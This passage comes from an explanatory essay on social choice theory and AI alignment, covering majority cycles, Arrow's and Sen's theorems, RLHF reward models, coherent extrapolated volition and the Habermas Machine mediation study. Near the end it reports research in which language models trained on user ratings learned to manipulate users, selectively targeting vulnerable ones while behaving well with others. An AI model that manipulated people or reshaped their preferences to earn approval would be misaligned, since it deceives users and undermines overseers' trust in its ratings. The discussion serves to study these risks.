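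Simulated people follow rules the researchers chose, so we can't use these results to estimate how often real discussions create cycles. But participants in a Deliberative Poll have agreed to spend a weekend listening to strangers, and may be less attached to their opinions than members of a divided committee. The findings from the polls and the simulations could therefore both be accurate, but for different groups.

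### How often do majorities cycle?

How much discussion can do to protect majority rule from cycles depends on how common cycles would be without it. Suppose all rankings without ties are equally likely. With three people and three options, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 5.6%. With three options and a growing number of voters, the chance that no option beats or ties with every other approaches 8.8%. List and colleagues give the corresponding figures as 25% for five options and 37% for seven.

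Real electorates seem to have far fewer cycles. List cites several studies that found cycles rare even without organised discussion, though he and his colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that not everyone in the field accepted this. One explanation is that the assumption of equally likely rankings is close to the worst case. Under it, people are as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for any pair of options, so chance alone determines each majority.

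A slight imbalance makes a cycle very unlikely in a large electorate. Suppose each voter is one percentage point more likely than before to have the ranking ABC, and one point less likely to have CBA. Each voter then has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, and the same is true for B to C and for A to C. Among a million voters, the proportion who prefer A to B will typically differ from 51% by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. Majorities will therefore almost certainly prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which gives the ranking ABC. Robert Goodin and Christian List showed in 2001 that small imbalances of this sort make the chance of a cycle approach zero as the electorate grows.

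To prevent cycles in a large group, then, discussion only has to make some rankings a little more common than others in a suitable way. Shared interests, parties and newspapers may do this before any formal discussion starts, which may be why every issue in the Deliberative Polls had a majority winner from the beginning.

But some imbalances have the opposite effect. If ABC, BCA and CAB each become one percentage point more likely, and the other three rankings each become one point less likely, a voter has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring B to C and of preferring C to A. A large electorate will then almost certainly have a cycle. List considers such patterns more contrived than those that prevent cycles, and for most issues he is probably right. They could still arise if a population divided into three groups of similar size with the same concerns as the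 three neighbours who disagreed about energy.

A small committee can't rely on large numbers to even out chance differences between its members, so it may gain more from discussion. One or two people can also create a cycle more easily in a small committee, as person 3 would have done in the original example by switching back from ACB to CAB.

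## What does the answer mean for AI meant to follow humanity's preferences?

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it acts as people intend, but people often intend different things. Many developers train language models, AI systems that produce text, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. When raters disagree, this process has to combine their preferences.

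### Can one system follow everybody?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) treats the raters as voters and the system's possible outputs as options. In Mishra's example, 30% of the raters have the ranking ABC, 45% have BCA and 25% have CAB. B has the most first-place votes. But if the developer removes C, which has the fewest, and counts again, A beats B by 55% to 45%. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training an AI system democratically. Two developers could hire raters with the same preferences but use different rules, and their systems could then behave differently. He therefore wants developers to publish the rule they use.

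Arrow's theorem shows that every rule has some defect, but a developer can still treat all raters equally, as the Borda count does, and developers can still agree on one rule. The theorem also needs unrestricted domain, which Mishra leaves out of his list of Arrow's conditions. The omission matters because a developer can narrow the range of rankings by choosing the raters. According to Mishra, OpenAI used raters for GPT-4 who agreed with its own researchers. That may prevent cycles, but people who disagree with the researchers have no say.

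A language model has to give one answer instead of ranking several, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that choose a single winner.

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Sen showed that if at least two people each have the final say over some private matter, the result can conflict with a preference everyone shares. Mishra illustrates this with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (A), that it isn't (B), and that the matter is complicated (C). One rater ranks them CAB and the other ranks them BCA. But these rankings don't produce a conflict. Both raters prefer C to A, and if the second rater decides between B and C, the result is BCA, which is consistent.

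The conflict appears if the second rater ranks them ABC instead. Both raters now prefer A to B, so A goes above B. If the first rater decides between A and C, and the second between B and C, then C goes above A and B goes above C, which completes a cycle.

Mishra infers that no system can respect every user's private preferences, and recommends building systems for particular groups or tasks. Building separate systems works best when people care only about the answers they receive, because different people can then get different answers. It works less well when people also care about what others are told, as they might with statements about a political party. A smaller group still faces Arrow's theorem unless its members' rankings vary less.

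Korinek and Balwit (2022) had already taken a more hopeful view in *Aligned with Whom?*. They distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates a system, from social alignment, which also considers the system's effects on everyone else. They argue that partial social alignment remains possible even if no system can satisfy society as a whole. For example, if Mishra's raters all ranked a fourth option, D, below A, B and C, they would still have no majority winner among those three, but a system that never chose D would respect everything they agree on. This approach achieves less when people agree on less.

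### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future AI system, far more capable than people, should predict and act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together".

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that, in a sense, Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred would be horrified by the decision once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count the decision as part of what Fred wants.

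The proposal first extrapolates how people's wishes would develop, then combines the predicted wishes into a decision. The extrapolation includes how people would influence one another, so it resembles a discussion that takes place only in the system's predictions.

Arrow's theorem does not restrict the extrapolation step, which produces a profile of preferences rather than a social ranking. List's theorem about discussion is more relevant, since under its five conditions nobody can change their mind. But one of those conditions is consensus preservation, which extrapolation should sometimes violate. If everyone wanted box A because of the same mistake, the system ought to overturn their agreement.

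Arrow's theorem can apply to the combining step if people still disagree after the extrapolation. lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a case where people's beliefs converge but their preferences don't. The post asks for a decision rule that has no dictator, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, respects unanimous preferences, and doesn't change its ranking of A and B when someone introduces C. (Like Arrow's story of the dead candidate, the last requirement changes the list of options, whereas independence concerns a change in preferences.)

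lukeprog's way out is to use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. He claims that the brain records this strength in a natural unit, the rate at which nerve cells fire. In the comments, Kaj Sotala worried that this was a dangerous oversimplification, and Wei Dai objected that it would be morally indefensible to use the brain's own units to decide how much each person counts.

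Wei Dai noted that economists can describe the same preferences with many different sets of numbers. Suppose person 1 gives A three points and B one, while person 2 gives A none and B one. A wins, three points to two. If we multiply person 2's numbers by 100, they describe the same preferences, but B now wins, 101 points to three. Another commenter, roystgnr, pointed out that people who could modify their own minds might deliberately scale up their numbers to gain more influence.

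Knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem, because Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if we can't compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, a 2013 LessWrong post, suggested that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is more relevant than Arrow's. Harsanyi gave conditions under which a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. But his theorem doesn't determine the weights, so we would still have to decide how much each person counts.

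Yudkowsky's combining step also takes into account how strong preferences are. He says that a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. This makes the step different from the rules Arrow studied, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which Wei Dai thought nobody knew how to do.

The combining step also doesn't have to reach a decision every time. Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable, and to shut down safely if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. He also requires more agreement for the system to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one. A rule that can leave some options unranked gives up part of social ordering, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out. But if the system does nothing whenever people disagree, those who prefer the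 status quo get their way, just as they do in a committee that keeps its current arrangement until everyone agrees to change it.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky revised these rules, deciding that the system should first work out what procedure people would want and that his rules about agreement might apply only at a later stage. But if people can foresee the results, a vote on procedures can reproduce a majority cycle, as in the committee's vote on the order of its steps.

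### The Habermas Machine

A more modest proposal uses AI to help people reach agreement themselves. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. They ran the experiments in 2023 with Chinchilla, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

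The participants never spoke to one another. In groups of about five, they considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in these steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and usually the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. The system repeats this step to produce several statements.
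3. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
4. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those.
5. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which starts from majority votes between pairs of options. If those votes form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. In Mishra's example, A beats B with 55% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 70%. B also beats A indirectly, through C, with a strength of 70%. This is stronger than A's direct victory over B, so B ranks above A, and the full ranking is B, C, A.

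Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because near-copies of a statement don't split the vote, a property called independence of clones. This is different from Arrow's independence condition, which the Schulze method violates. For example, if the 25% with the ranking CAB switch to ABC, everyone's preference between A and B stays the same, but A now beats both B and C by majority and moves above B in the group ranking.

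The machine's vote therefore has the kind of defect that Arrow's theorem predicts. The machine's advantage is that it can write new options. Lazar and Manuali (2025) point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that standard social choice theory only measures support for a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can propose a statement that more people would accept. They describe an earlier project on abortion policy in which 84% of participants said that the statement the system assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Such a system might find an option that everyone prefers to those in a cycle.

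Participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time, although the mediators were not professionals. In three sets of experiments, they preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

The researchers also asked participants to agree or disagree with a position on each question, before and after the whole session. They measured agreement in a group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a split of four to one scores 60 points.

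| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups, first set of experiments | 22.8% | 38.6% |

Average agreement rose by about eight points over the three sets. It didn't change in a separate experiment where people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, which suggests that mediation caused the increase. The mediator may not need to be a machine, since views also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the more popular statement.

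These figures don't show whether the machine makes majority cycles less likely. They measure agreement on a single position that people can support or oppose, and majority rule already satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two options. To find out whether mediation helps with three or more options, researchers would have to compare people's full rankings before and after mediation, as List and colleagues did for the Deliberative Polls.

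Larger groups raise further problems. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* considers how the machine might serve 1,000 residents. They could form 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the results. The smaller steps would be easier for people to check, but the result could depend on who sits where. Suppose nine people at three tables of three choose between A and B, and each table adopts its majority's view. If the four people who favour A sit in pairs at two tables, A wins both tables and therefore the overall vote, although five of the nine prefer B.

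The same article warns that the machine may predict some people's rankings less accurately than others', especially those of people who don't write in standard English. Even a perfectly fair voting rule would then treat these people unfairly, because it would count votes they wouldn't have cast. The article suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions.

Lazar and Manuali doubt that language models belong in formal decisions at all. They argue that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences, and that AI shouldn't replace these procedures. But they think language models could improve the informal public debate in which people learn about issues and hold leaders to account.

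### Is it enough to design a procedure instead of a goal?

A procedure for combining people's preferences is subject to the same impossibility results as a voting rule, even if nobody thinks of it as one. Giving an AI system a fair procedure for learning what people want therefore doesn't avoid these results. It may seem safer than writing down a goal for the system, because whoever writes the goal is likely to favour their own values.

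This can happen in RLHF. Developers often train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. Suppose five raters each compare every pair of three answers. With the scores that best fit their choices, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score means more expected wins, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

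But each rater gives an answer one win for every answer ranked below it, which is exactly how the Borda count awards points. The developer has therefore adopted a rule that breaks independence without ever choosing one. (Real reward models see only some of the pairs and generalise between similar answers, so they may follow the Borda count only roughly.)

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find the same problem throughout the development of AI systems. Developers also decide whether to build a system, which data to use and what to train it for, and they usually combine other people's preferences on these matters implicitly or not at all. Bachmann and colleagues want to use social choice theory to evaluate each decision. They add that people should decide democratically how much weight each group gets, which is itself a collective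 decision.

Making the rule explicit lets people choose which defect to accept, but it doesn't remove the impossibility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can give minorities too little weight. It shows that, in a simplified setting, finding the system that maximises social welfare is a standard optimisation problem. It also shows that developers can build in other social goals, but someone still has to choose the goal.

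In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on, rather than those people's combined preferences. We expect a doctor, for example, to follow the norms of medicine rather than a weighted sum of patients' wishes. People can agree on some standards and leave other matters open, so they don't have to rank every possible outcome. But negotiation can fail, and if people must choose between three incompatible standards, their combined preferences can still form a cycle.

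### When a system changes the preferences it is judged by

A system that earns approval by satisfying people's final preferences can also earn it by changing them. Suppose three people start with the ranking ABC and two with BCA. The system chooses one option and gets a point for each person whose final favourite it chooses. If it leaves their preferences alone, it can get at most three points, by choosing A. If it first persuades everyone that C is best, it can choose C and get five points, even though all five people originally preferred B to C.

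Human persuaders can do this too, like the chair who could persuade 99 voters to adopt any ranking. But an AI system can talk to millions of people, and training can reward it for influencing them even if its developers never intended that.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues argue that standard alignment methods assume people's preferences stay the same, as Arrow assumed they do during the decision process. Where the assumption is false, these methods can reward a system for changing people's preferences in ways they wouldn't want. Later that year, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them while behaving well with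 the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products.

The Habermas Machine has some protection against this, because it uses the opinions and criticisms people wrote to predict how they would rank the drafts, and chooses between drafts based on those predictions. But the researchers trained it on rankings that people gave after reading the statements, so a statement that changed readers' minds could have scored well for that reason. In the main experiments, the majority also gained support more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

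Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine's own bias might explain the changes. In a separate trial with 200 people representative of the British population, groups tended to move in the same direction on several questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no clear evidence that groups moved towards a position because the machine's statements leaned that way. This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a small effect, which could still matter if governments used such a system widely.

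Judging a system by people's starting preferences would remove its incentive to change them, but the system would then also act on people's mistakes. In the village where the water at A contains arsenic, such a system would score best by putting the well at A, and would have no incentive to tell anyone about the laboratory report. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and found that each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

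Coherent extrapolated volition tries to avoid both problems by judging the system against what people would want if they were better informed. If its predictions were accurate, the system would gain nothing by manipulating people. But people couldn't easily check those predictions, and if they objected to a decision, the system's defenders could reply that wiser versions of them would approve. Yudkowsky saw this danger when people make such claims about one another. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's true wishes. Yudkowsky thought an AI system could sometimes go further, but that it should need much stronger evidence to do something people couldn't yet understand than to warn them that they would regret a choice.
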